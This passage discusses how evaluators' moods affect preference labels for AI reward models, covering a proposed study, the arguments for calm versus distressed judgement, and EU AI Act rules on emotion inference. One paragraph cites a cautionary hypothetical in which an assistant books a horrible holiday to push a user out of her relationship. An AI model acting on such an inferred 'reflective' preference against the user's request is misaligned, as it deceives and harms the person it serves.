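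Knowing how someone reached a decision can also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. She stays in, either because she expects to win and wants the money, or because she believes Bob has the cards and wants to flatter him by letting him win. Her reasoning would reveal which she wants. Evaluators can describe their reasoning too, though the workers in Wu's experiment readily justified choices they hadn't made.

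### A study that could narrow the possibilities

Suppose 100 evaluators compare replies over several weeks, each in a different random order, and see some pairs again on another day. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether presentation order affects answers, so the left and right replies should be swapped in half of the repeated pairs.

Other pairs have a known correct answer, to reveal carelessness. The next day, evaluators review some of the pairs they judged, without seeing which reply they chose.

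Evaluators also rate how pleasant their mood is and how tired they feel. Asking these questions could change the results, because in Schwarz and Clore's experiments, pointing out a cause for a bad mood removed its effect on people's judgements. To test this, researchers could ask the questions before some sittings, after others, and not at all in a few.

The instructions matter too. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one evaluator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and that repeating items won't reveal the difference if each evaluator is consistent. It would be clearer to ask separately which reply is more comforting now and which will have helped more in a week.

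Suppose people change 35% of their choices between good and bad moods, and bad moods increase the share of wins for short replies by 3 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, a study would need about 3,000 repeated pairs, each judged by the same person in both moods, or 30 for each of 100 evaluators. Researchers can't schedule moods, so if half of the repeats fell in the same mood as the first judgment, each evaluator would need about 60. These figures treat all the repeats as independent, so a real study would probably need more.

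| What changes in a bad mood | Most natural interpretation |
|---|---|
| Evaluators get more known answers wrong and reverse other choices in no consistent direction. | The mood makes them less careful. |
| They get no more known answers wrong but choose more short replies, and they reject those choices the next day. | The mood biases them by their own later standard. |
| They get no more known answers wrong but choose more short replies, and the next day they still think those replies suit a distressed reader. | The mood may have helped them notice something. |

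These interpretations rely on normative assumptions. The first assumes that evaluators who are careless about mathematics also tend to be careless about condolences. The second assumes that a person's later judgement has more authority than their earlier one.

Moods also aren't randomly assigned. Someone in a bad mood may have slept badly, and the lack of sleep, rather than the mood, could be affecting their choices. Researchers can randomise breaks or the material people read beforehand, but not earlier events such as a cancelled train that morning.

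Another weakness of the next-day review is that evaluators who remember their choices may defend them too readily. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak.

Most reviews would also take place after people had calmed down. In a fairer design, distressed evaluators would review choices they had made while calm. If people in each state rejected the choices they had made in the other, the study would measure the conflict without showing which judgement to follow.

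### The case for calm judgement

One reason to favour calm judgement is that people often regret choices made in the heat of the moment. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, such as comfort and relief, from practical goals, long-term commitments and values. These can conflict, as when someone plans to wait for a larger reward but then takes a smaller one sooner. States such as hunger and arousal change how patient people are and how they judge risk. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI influence on people's preferences should meet certain conditions, including that those people would endorse it on reflection.

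By that standard, the user who is furious with her sister should get the reply she would choose once she had calmed down. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly warn that a health assistant could learn to give answers that comfort patients in the moment instead of ones that help them over time.

### The case for judging in the user's state

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that models should adapt to a person's urgency, stress, confidence and goals because these all affect which response suits that person. The paper relies on other people's research and doesn't measure how much these factors matter.

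One reason calm evaluators might misjudge a distressed user's needs is what psychologists call a hot–cold empathy gap, which is a person's difficulty, while calm, in predicting what they would want in an emotional state, or the reverse. A calm evaluator may read four paragraphs of condolence with ease and not realise that a grieving person would give up after the first, whereas a distressed evaluator might notice this immediately.

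But the gap works in both directions, so a distressed evaluator may be a poor judge of what the user will be glad of next week. Distress also varies in kind, and even an evaluator whose distress closely matches the user's can judge badly. An evaluator who is furious with her own sister may understand the user's anger perfectly and, because of that, choose the reply that makes the quarrel worse.

Distressed evaluators may be better at judging what is bearable to read, and calm ones at foreseeing a reply's consequences. A developer could use calm judgements to set a minimum standard and distressed judgements to choose among the replies that meet it. In the earlier example, if a reply needs a score of at least 1 from calm evaluators, A and C qualify, and distressed evaluators prefer C. This approach resembles Gârbacea's proposal to let models adapt to individuals within safety limits that apply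 to everyone. The developer still has to choose the minimum, and B would win if it were 0.

### What if neither state reveals a settled preference?

If people construct preferences on the spot, the user may have no true preference for one state to reveal and the other to hide, though both arguments can suggest otherwise. The calm evaluator's choice would then be a judgement made under particular conditions, like the choice made in distress.

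Reflection doesn't always produce a stable answer either. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a study in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after researchers argued for one solution to a decision puzzle. What people endorse on reflection may therefore depend partly on who has tried to persuade them.

Even if calm judgement doesn't reveal a hidden truth, it may deserve more weight because people usually have to live with the consequences after the emotion has passed. This argument applies well to an angry message, which may damage a relationship for years. It applies less well to someone who has been grieving for months and will probably still be grieving next week.

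A reward model can also give too much weight to what people would want after reflection. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay about AI and conflicting human motives, gives an example in which someone asks an assistant to find a nice holiday destination for a couple. The assistant works out that the user would, after enough thought, want to leave the relationship, so it books somewhere horrible to hasten the break-up. The essay also considers asking people which of their preferences they would prefer to act on, but concludes that their answers would conflict in the same way. Someone may want their calm judgement to prevail when they are calm, but want to be taken seriously as they are when they are distressed.

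Kanwal and Tran add that a system's replies can change what people want later. A reply that matches a user's distress could soothe it or prolong it, so the developer's choice of which state counts may affect the user's later state. A developer can't detect this from labels collected in a single sitting and would need to follow users over time.

For a single conversation, a simpler approach is to ask the user whether she wants practical advice or just someone to listen. Her answer is better evidence of what she wants than the mood of a stranger who judged a similar conversation months ago, though it won't show which reply she will be grateful for later.

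### Consent and the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

Evaluators have reasons to object to having their moods recorded. Mortágua's system gives more work to people who are cheerful and rested. If evaluators are paid per task, they could lose income by reporting a bad mood, which would give them a reason to report a good one. The data would then be unreliable as well as unfair to collect. Mortágua suggests that pupil size and heart-rate variability could be more objective measures, but using them to infer evaluators' moods could be illegal in the European Union.

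Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Recital 44*, an explanatory passage of the Act, cites the imbalance of power at work and serious doubts about the science of emotion recognition. Violations can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual global turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

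The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) limit the ban to inferences from biometric data but define such data broadly, including facial expressions, voice, eye movements, heartbeat, brain recordings and typing patterns. The ban protects contractors and self-employed people as well as employees, and it applies to virtual workplaces, so it can cover an evaluator working from home. The table applies these guidelines to preference labelling.

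| Practice | Probable position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Inferring an evaluator's annoyance from their face, voice or brain activity | Banned |
| Inferring boredom from the way they type | Banned |
| Inferring irritation from the words of their written comments | Outside the ban, because written text is not biometric data |
| Estimating how tired they are | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |
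| Asking them to report their mood | Outside the ban, if no AI system infers emotions from biometric data |
| Using response times to estimate how strongly they prefer an answer | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act's ban covers response times, because the strength of a preference isn't obviously an emotion and the time someone takes to click isn't obviously biometric data. A brain recording that shows whether someone noticed an error is also a borderline case. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't distinguish moods from emotions, so it is uncertain whether the ban covers mood detection. But the European Commission says "emotion" should be read broadly and that employers can't escape the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. A developer would therefore be taking a risk by relying on such distinctions.

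The safety exception covers only protecting life and health, and the medical exception covers only certified medical devices. Neither would let a developer use cameras to monitor evaluators' general stress or look for burnout, even for the evaluators' own benefit. The ban also has no exception for workers who agree to be monitored.

Practices outside the ban still have to comply with data protection law. In a 2022 case described by the Future of Privacy Forum, the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls, and stressed that employees are vulnerable because they are subordinate to their employer. The European Commission's guidelines also cite a directive on platform work, which applies from December 2026 and could matter to evaluators who find tasks through online platforms.

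Consent to mood reports means little if people can lose work for refusing. A developer who wants honest answers should make the questions optional, keep individual answers away from managers, and ensure that the answers can't affect anyone's pay or tasks. These conditions would rule out Mortágua's proposal to use the answers to assign work, but not the study described above.

The rules differ for users. The Act doesn't count it as emotion recognition if a developer sets $s$ by inferring a user's distress from a typed message, because the inference uses only text. Inferring distress from the user's voice does count, and the Act classes systems that do this as high-risk where it allows them. The workplace ban could apply if the user is an employee talking to a voice assistant that their employer provides.
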